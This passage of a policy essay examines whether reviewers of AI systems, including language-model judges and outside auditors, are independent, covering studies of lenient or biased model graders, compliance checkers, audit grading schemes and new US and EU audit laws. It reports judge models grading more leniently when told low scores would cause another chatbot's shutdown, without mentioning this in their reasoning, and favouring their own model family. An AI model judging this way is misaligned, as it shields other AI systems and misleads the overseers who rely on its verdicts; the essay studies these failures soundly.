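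Marino and colleagues then gave ten models the same task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, scoring within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was the most lenient, scoring above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%. On average, five models scored higher than the experts and five scored lower. GPT-4o, the third most lenient, became less lenient when the researchers asked it to be "harsh" and "critical", but it then did worse on every other measure. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore make a model stricter or more lenient, though not necessarily more accurate.

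Gemini's agreement with the median of the three experts' scores was 0.863, higher than the experts' agreement with one another on a similar scale. The median is easier to agree with, however, because it contains less random error than a single expert's score.

Newer models have replaced all ten, and there seems to be no published run of the benchmark with their successors. In a more recent test, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the Act to five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems, two of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only two of the specialised assistants consistently did better than the general systems. The organisers had approached about 50 companies, laboratories and individuals. Five took part, and two of those chose to remain anonymous after seeing their results. The test measured knowledge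 of the law, which a reviewer needs but which doesn't guarantee a sound verdict on a particular system.

A model can also give the right verdict without using the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deleted, swapped or negated the rule in compliance cases from 20 domains, and the verdicts of the five models they tested often stayed the same. The general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues think the verdicts stayed the same mostly because many cases were easy, and a model could recognise the breach without reading the rule. Models followed the rule closely in cases where deleting it had changed a correct answer, but this is partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the rule mattered.

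### Who offers compliance checkers

Companies can already use free online tools to check which parts of the AI Act apply to their systems. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*.

| Provider | Number of checkers | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | Five questionnaires and one chatbot |
| Non-profit organisations | 2 | Questionnaires |
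| European Commission | 1 | Questionnaire |
| Academics | 2 | Tools that analyse test results or documentation |
| Independent developer | 1 | Chatbot built on ChatGPT |

Only the two chatbots use AI. Several providers also sell legal advice or compliance software, so they might gain when a checker finds that a user has many duties. Tao and colleagues did not test whether answers differ by type of provider, and most types have too few checkers for a reliable comparison.

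Tao and colleagues' results do show large differences among companies' checkers. One from the certification firm TÜV treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while one from TRAIL asked specifically about law enforcement in public places, which is closer to the Act. The researchers also ran six invented systems through the eight questionnaires and measured the share of sentences in the reports that contained hedging words such as "may". Company tools produced both the lowest average, 34%, and the highest, 92%. The European Commission's tool averaged 83%.

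None of the 12 checkers tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent, so a company can leave out a fact or rephrase its description until it gets a better result. This takes a few minutes, whereas opinion shopping among auditors means paying a fee each time.

The chatbot built on ChatGPT wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. Tao and colleagues also show a chatbot changing its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user correctly objected. But users, like the New York employers who blamed bad audit results on wrong data, have little reason to object to mistakes in their favour.

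### Sides in the prompt

People assigned different sides tend to interpret the same file in their own side's favour, and a prompt can assign a side to a model. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a model list the risks of three AI systems from the viewpoints of eight or nine groups, such as surgeons, patients and administrators. They reworded each prompt several times and kept only the risks that appeared in every version that produced any risks. At least two groups differed on 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detector, 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle and 10 of 47 for a medical diagnosis tool.

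Some of that disagreement may be noise. If each of nine groups had a 5% chance of departing from the others at random, at least one would do so on 37% of risks. The prompts also changed the facts slightly. They described how people encounter the system, such as "surgeons using" a diagnosis tool or a tool "that impacts" patients, so the model was not reviewing the same file from each position.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Context Over Content*. Three models judged whether 1,520 chatbot responses were safe, first with neutral instructions and then with an added sentence saying that low scores would lead to the chatbot's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The largest effect was on subtly harmful responses, where one model's rate of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the sentence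 mentioned release to millions. This is surprising, because such a wide release should have been a reason for caution.

In 58 of 72 comparisons, the extra sentence made the verdicts more lenient or left them unchanged. Gupta and colleagues treat this as strong statistical evidence of leniency, but they count unchanged results as lenient, and many comparisons share the same neutral baseline. One of the models wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 judgments they might have affected. A model's explanation may therefore not reveal that the prompt influenced its verdict.

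Prompts can also make models too strict. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), models judging the work of AI agents often changed a correct verdict when the prompt included a different one, especially one attributed to an expert. On four of five datasets, false claims that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than false claims that it had succeeded. A company lawyer or an advocate might therefore get the verdict they want by telling the model that their experts had already reached it.

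Not every irrelevant detail has this effect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional framing barely affected models' decisions under fixed rules. In immigration cases, the shift was 0.8 percentage points, concentrated in one cluster of scenarios and models. The paper compared this with published results for people, who usually respond more strongly to framing, but did not test people on the same cases.

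Role effects are easier to measure in models than in people. A lawyer who has reviewed a file for one side can't forget having done so and review it again for the other. A regulator could have a model review the same file in three separate sessions, as the company's lawyer, as an inspector and as an advocate for rejected applicants, and publish all three verdicts. If the verdicts differed, readers would know that the result depended on the assigned role.

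### Preference for familiar text

A model can favour text from its own family (models from the same developer or line of development) even if the prompt is neutral. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers to 194 prompts, showing each pair in both orders and collecting 9,312 judgments. Any answer from a judge's own family came from a smaller or larger model, not from the judge itself.

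Awuni and colleagues tested whether language models favor answers from their own family by comparing different judges of the same answers, so that differences in answer quality would not be mistaken for favoritism. The judge from the Qwen family gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges, a preference of 7.6 percentage points. The average across all four families was 6.7 points. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and accounting for this cut the effect by 61%.

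The order of the answers was a more basic problem. In 55.4% of cases, swapping the two answers changed which one the judge preferred. An organisation could use a judge from an unrelated model family and still get an arbitrary verdict.

These were fairly old open-weight models, but newer ones show a similar preference. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to judge a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. This did not substantially change how the models compared. *Play Favorites* (2025), however, found that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted.

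The experiments compared chatbot answers, not compliance documents, and AIReg-Bench offers only weak evidence about such documents. An OpenAI model wrote the benchmark's documents, and the two most lenient OpenAI judges scored them well above the experts' median. But OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored them slightly below it, so a shared developer doesn't explain the leniency. The test by Virgolin and colleagues has a similar weakness, because GPT-5.4 graded the answers and two of the general-purpose systems ran on GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.4 favoured answers from OpenAI models, the specialised assistants would have looked worse by comparison, unless they used OpenAI models too. The graders checked each answer against yes-or-no criteria, which probably left less room for such a preference.

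### Evidence written by the company

The company's influence may be greatest when it writes everything the model reads. Developers who use PASTA describe their own system in a form. The tool's scores for violations had a correlation of 0.63 with the consensus of human experts, but that figure doesn't measure whether developers fill in the form truthfully. Marino and colleagues warn that companies could tailor their documents to get a favourable verdict.

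A document can also mislead without containing a false statement. *JANUS* (2026) measures this by having a model compare each sentence with the fact behind it and record whether the wording favours an institution's goal, for example by softening bad news. A regulator could apply this method to a company's documentation, but only if it had the facts from another source.

Using several models would not solve this problem, since they would all read the same slanted document. Such a document can mislead human reviewers too, but they can call an engineer or ask for the logs. In AIReg-Bench, the experts could consult outside sources, while the models had only the documents they were given.

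### Grading a reviewer's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scheme for grading the independence of audits of AI agents, which act without a person approving each step. Each audit gets separate grades from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI shares a model family or other components with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the overall grade, because a company that wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. The scheme also requires a named person, not an AI system, to issue the final opinion.

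Suppose a vendor must have its AI agent audited, and the agent rejects job applicants on its own. The table applies the scheme to five possible audits. The last column gives the share of faults missed by the agent that each audit would catch and report, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander's model. Each share is for the type of fault that the audit handles worst.

| Audit | Control | Shared AI | Evidence | Overall grade | Faults caught and reported |
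|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm paid by the vendor, using the agent's model to read the agent's own report | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Regulator, using the same model and report | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Firm paid by the vendor, using an unrelated model to read the same report | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Firm paid by the vendor, using the agent's model on tamper-evident logs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Firm paid by the vendor, using an unrelated model on tamper-evident logs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 45.8% |

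Replacing the paid firm with a regulator makes no difference here, because the regulator would read the same report with the same model. Rules that cover only who pays the auditor would not address this problem.

The percentages come from assumptions, not measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an auditor using the agent's own model family catches about 10% of the faults the agent missed, that an unrelated model catches about 51%, and that a hired firm reports 90% of what it catches. Multiplying these rates gives the last two rows. The 51% figure draws on a study of text judgments, not audits, in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. No comparable measurement supports the 10% figure.

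The overall grade can also rank audits wrongly. In the same model, an in-house team with entirely separate AI and the best evidence gets a grade of 1 but catches and reports 51.6% of faults, more than the firm with a grade of 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They also propose experiments with planted faults to measure how many each kind of auditor finds.

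## Rules meant to keep reviewers independent

Between April and September 2026, Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws on outside review of AI, and members of the US Congress proposed two more. Virginia's law only commissions a study. Most of the others rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. These measures restrict a reviewer's financial ties to the company under review, but they let the company choose its reviewer.

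### Illinois and the audit a developer buys

Illinois is the only state that requires large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor must sign the report. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting services to the developer.

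A flat fee does not remove the incentive to please the client. Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 in profit from each yearly audit, and expects to keep the client for four more years after a favourable report but to lose it after a critical one. The favourable report is worth $1.2 million in future profit, although the current fee is the same either way. A ban on result-based pay probably does little to reduce unconscious bias either. In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, different pay schemes had no detectable effect on the agents' private valuations.

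The developer also writes much of the standard. Each company publishes a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has followed it and met the Act's other duties. A vague framework makes the audit easier to pass, much as pymetrics could pass an audit against its own promises. But whether a company followed a written procedure is closer to a matter of fact than whether its models are safe enough, and forensic experts favored their own side less when they used the tool with fixed rules. The Illinois audits may therefore be fairly reliable about whether companies follow their frameworks, though that matters less than whether their models are safe.

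The Act's rules on access are stronger. An auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company can require the auditor to read documents on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits. State officials can also request the report, but the Act provides for them to receive it with redactions, so they may be unable to check whether a redaction was justified.

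A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a developer large enough to fall under the Act, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who misses a breach, so the auditor's threshold for reporting one will depend mostly on reputation and ordinary legal liability.

### Voluntary review in Connecticut and California

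Connecticut is trying IVOs on a small scale under a law its governor signed on 2 June (LegiScan, *CT HB05222* (2026)). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations for a pilot, and a policy institute will evaluate the programme and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly (2026)). Companies choose whether to take part. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, quotes a supporter who says companies will opt in for the benefits of being verified.

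Kalkar and colleagues report that one benefit for a verified company is that it can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. That gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient IVO. A company could also consult all five and use only the most favorable opinion. The state could prevent most of this by making companies disclose every IVO they consult. The pilot could also produce some of the missing evidence on AI reviewers if the state had two IVOs assess the same systems separately and compared their verdicts.

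California's SB 813, signed on 9 September, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept market-rate pay from the company it assesses, as long as the pay does not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on that company.

Evaluators of frontier models may struggle to meet that criterion. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, reports that one METR investigation of an OpenAI security incident used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigation also used a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. The free credits might count as operational dependence, depending on how the agency interprets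 the term. Using a related model is the problem that Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade for shared AI is meant to expose, and SB 813's criteria don't mention it.

SB 813 does not require any company to use an IVO, and McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary. As with other voluntary audits, a high pass rate would show little about the companies that stay out. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a recognised standard will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

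A companion law, AB 1405, has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules of the new state laws. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with California law must register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules for registered auditors.

- They can't audit a system or process that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
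- They can't assign anyone who held a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months.
- The people doing the audit can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client until it is over.

The rule on jobs would cover the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic, but only if METR's assessment counted as an audit of compliance with state law. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped this, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer from the client the day after signing the report. How much this matters is unclear, because state bank supervisors were stricter where examiners more often left for jobs in finance.

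Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence standards instead of these rules. That avoids duplication, but professional standards may not be enough to keep reviewers independent. Arthur Andersen worked under such standards when it audited Enron.

### The federal bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues add that people could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct.

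Immunity from lawsuits would raise a reviewer's threshold for finding a breach, because the reviewer could not be sued for missing one. Immunity could still be worth having if capable evaluators would otherwise refuse the work, since a lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small nonprofit.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a yearly audit that closely follows Illinois's, with the same bans on financial interests and result-based pay. One improvement is that companies would have to send the government unredacted copies of any publications they redact, although a separate clause gives officials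 only a redacted version of the audit report on request.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions are adequate, which is much harder than judging whether a company followed its own framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree, and a developer would have good reason to find out in advance which one was more likely to agree with it.

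An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. This would help in an emergency, but a false alarm could lead to the suspension of a client's most valuable product. An IVO might therefore hesitate to report a risk, especially if it hoped to be hired again, just as the auditors were reluctant to warn investors about a failing client.

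The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry. None of the state laws provides for regular outside monitoring of this kind. But the sponsors intend the bill to override closely related state laws, and they name Illinois's as an example. The bill could therefore replace a state audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

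### Self-assessment in the European Union

Under Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and education. New York City requires an outside auditor for a tool that ranks job applicants, but the AI Act does not.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such checks. AI that is part of a product already subject to outside checks, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for that product.

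Providers can generally choose their notified body, so they could look for one likely to give a favorable assessment. But the Act requires notified bodies to be independent of both the provider and its competitors, while the US laws don't explicitly require independence from competitors. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for hiring tools and similar systems were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

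### A voluntary standard and its critic

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. METR used the standard for its report on four developers. In September 2026, after several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

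The letter goes further than the US laws in several ways. It calls on companies to

- use evaluators that have no other significant business with them;
- embed more than one organisation, and let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff;
- let evaluators speak to the board without management filtering what they say;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report.

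Only the last of these directly addresses dependence on future fees. The letter leaves open who would provide the money, and a company could still retaliate by not inviting the evaluator back. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, so they would benefit if labs embedded more evaluators, but they would also have to follow the restrictions.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. On its checklist, evaluators state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the AI company or a direct competitor. The checklist doesn't cover a job that ended last month, a recent consulting contract or a pending offer. METR could therefore truthfully answer "No" while one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

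METR did disclose the job talks, but not in that answer. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, which seems to cover them. But a general requirement leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, and people tend to underestimate how much their own position affects them. Bak-Coleman gives two other examples, in which a former OpenAI consultant and a former OpenAI employee worked on evaluations of the company's models. The examples show that the gaps exist in practice, but not that any of these evaluations was wrong.

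AEF-1 also bars the AI company under review from controlling its evaluator, but it doesn't bar a rival company from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of the assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but AEF-1 would not prevent Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor with a rival model would presumably prefer a harsh verdict on OpenAI, so any bias could work against the company under review, while most independence rules address bias in its favor.

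The remaining criticisms concern family and friends, donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of future access. The hope of access may matter most for an evaluator like METR, which depends on labs for access but not for money. Better disclosure would not help much, because everybody already knows about this dependence. Bak-Coleman writes that people involved in the forum had responded to an earlier post by pointing to AEF-1. That is a fair response to a charge that the forum had no rules, but it does not address the specific gaps.

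Brundage and colleagues propose tighter rules, including a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They would also standardise the terms of audits, so that a company could not reject one auditor for demanding the right to publish and hire another that doesn't. A company could still look for an auditor with a lenient decision threshold. They recommend that a nonprofit oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of US public companies.

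They also want each audit to carry one of four assurance levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible. A separate 2025 proposal would attach an "audit card" to each result, listing who the auditors were, what access they had and who checked their work. Readers could use such labels to judge how far to trust a favourable verdict, but the auditor would remain just as dependent on the client. Many contributors to the assurance-level proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

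### Taking the choice away from the company

Kalkar and colleagues propose a larger change, in which AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund. The fund's administrator would choose and pay an IVO for each assessment, and a separate body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the fund.

Before any testing, a written plan would set out the question, the methods and the evidence needed. This would make it harder to run many tests and report only the convenient ones. If the company refused to provide something, a neutral arbitrator would settle the dispute. The IVO could also conclude that it had too little evidence to reach a verdict, so a company could not earn a pass by withholding data. The oversight body would later re-examine a random sample of assessments, along with those that carried high stakes or prompted credible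 complaints. IVOs could not sell companies advice on fixing the problems their assessments find.

This is the closest AI proposal to the Gujarat reform, which also combined assigned auditors, central payment and random checks. The Gujarat results are a good reason to try the proposal on requirements with a reproducible test, but a weaker guide to contested questions, such as whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

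Funds of this kind already exist in other fields. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust keeps the Board's members off Meta's payroll, but the Board still relies on the company to top up the trust. Compulsory fees avoid that problem. Since 1992, US drug companies have had to pay fees towards the government's review of their products.

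Compulsory fees can still make reviewers dependent if a few companies supply most of the money, as may have happened to state supervisors who relied on large banks' fees. A fund for reviewing frontier AI might have only five or six major payers. They couldn't refuse to pay, but they could lobby for a smaller budget. Some of the people who wrote the proposal also have an interest in it, because they work for organisations that might carry out or support such assessments.

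None of the US laws guarantees affected groups a place in a review. Illinois's audits cover only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so they would not cover a chatbot wrongly rejecting a job applicant. California's SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency can consult labour, consumer and civil society groups "as appropriate", but doesn't have to give them a seat. Kalkar and colleagues want disabled people, for instance, to help test whether AI tools are accessible in the homes and workplaces where people use them.

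Giving affected people seats among the reviewers would mainly change what reviewers look for and whose losses they count. There is very little evidence on whether it would change verdicts, because the participants in Jackson and colleagues' study only stood in for the people affected.

### Costs, expertise and political control

Stricter rules cost money, and the cost may fall hardest on reviewers with the fewest ties to industry. A software industry group objected to AB 1405, arguing that the field was young and audits were expensive, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The California Legislature's *AB 1405*, an analysis of a July 2025 version of the bill, put the registry's cost to the state at $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors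 registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large consulting firm could absorb but a small nonprofit probably couldn't. Industry has also objected to federal audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. Suppose there are 50 experts in a type of safety test and five leading labs, and each expert has a 40% chance of having had a tie to any given lab in the past four years. Excluding experts with ties to the lab under review leaves about 30. If the rule also excludes those with ties to the lab's four competitors, and the ties are independent, about four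 remain (50 × 0.6⁵). In practice, the same people probably have ties to several labs, so more than four would remain. Still, closing every loophole that Bak-Coleman identifies could leave too few reviewers to do the work.

Bak-Coleman notes that when US heart specialists write medical guidelines, a panel member with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI review could similarly let a former lab employee explain how a test works while others decide what the result means. The review would keep the former employee's expertise, but that person could still influence the people deciding.

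Rotating reviewers or using several of them exposes a lab's secrets to more people. If a lab replaces its ten-person review team every year, 50 outsiders learn its secrets over five years, instead of the ten who would if the team stayed the same. Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on IVOs and controlled rooms where reviewers can read material but not copy it. Those restrictions protect the lab, but they make it harder for a second reviewer to check the first one's work.

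Whoever licenses or assigns the reviewers can also bias the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license every IVO. An administration that wanted faster AI development could favour lenient bodies. If the law allowed the government to assign reviewers, an administration hostile to a particular company could assign it a harsh one. In the bank study, state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones when local unemployment was high, which gives some reason to worry about political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be better protected from political change, and point to the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. A private body would, however, need protection from the industry.

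Some defenders of the current arrangements argue that insiders and contractors find more problems because they have more access. The evidence partly supports them. Bond ratings became more informative when issuers began to pay, and government lawyers were the first to identify Robodebt's central flaw. An independent reviewer without access can be nearly useless. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and failed to give the state's Auditor General complete and timely data. The audits suffered even though the Auditor General had no need to please the agency. This evidence supports giving independent reviewers the access that contractors have, as Illinois does, more than it supports letting companies choose their reviewers.

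The table compares the main rules with the evidence for each.

| Rule | Where it appears | Mechanism it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | AEF-1, Illinois | Mostly appearance; does little about fees or motivated reasoning | Weak, and some research suggests it can backfire |
| No result-based pay | Illinois, California, FRONTIER Act | Direct payment for a verdict, but not the hope of renewal | Weak; one small experiment found no effect of pay on private judgments |
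| No job talks, or a cooling-off period | AB 1405, Brundage and colleagues | Hope of a future job | Mixed; bank examiners point the other way |
| No auditing of one's own work | AB 1405 | Motivated reasoning | Plausible, but indirect |
| Licences that a public body can withdraw | FRONTIER Act, SB 813 | Cost of missing a breach | Weak without checks on reviewers' work |
| Random re-checks of reviewers | Kalkar and colleagues | Cost of missing a breach | Moderate for pollution audits; untested for AI |
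| Assigned reviewers and pooled fees | Kalkar and colleagues | Future fees and opinion shopping | Strong for pollution audits, as part of a package; untested for AI |
| Several reviewers who publish their disagreements | Embedding letter | Opinion shopping and motivated reasoning | Mostly theoretical |
| Seats for affected groups | Kalkar and colleagues, in part | Scope, and whose losses count | Very weak |
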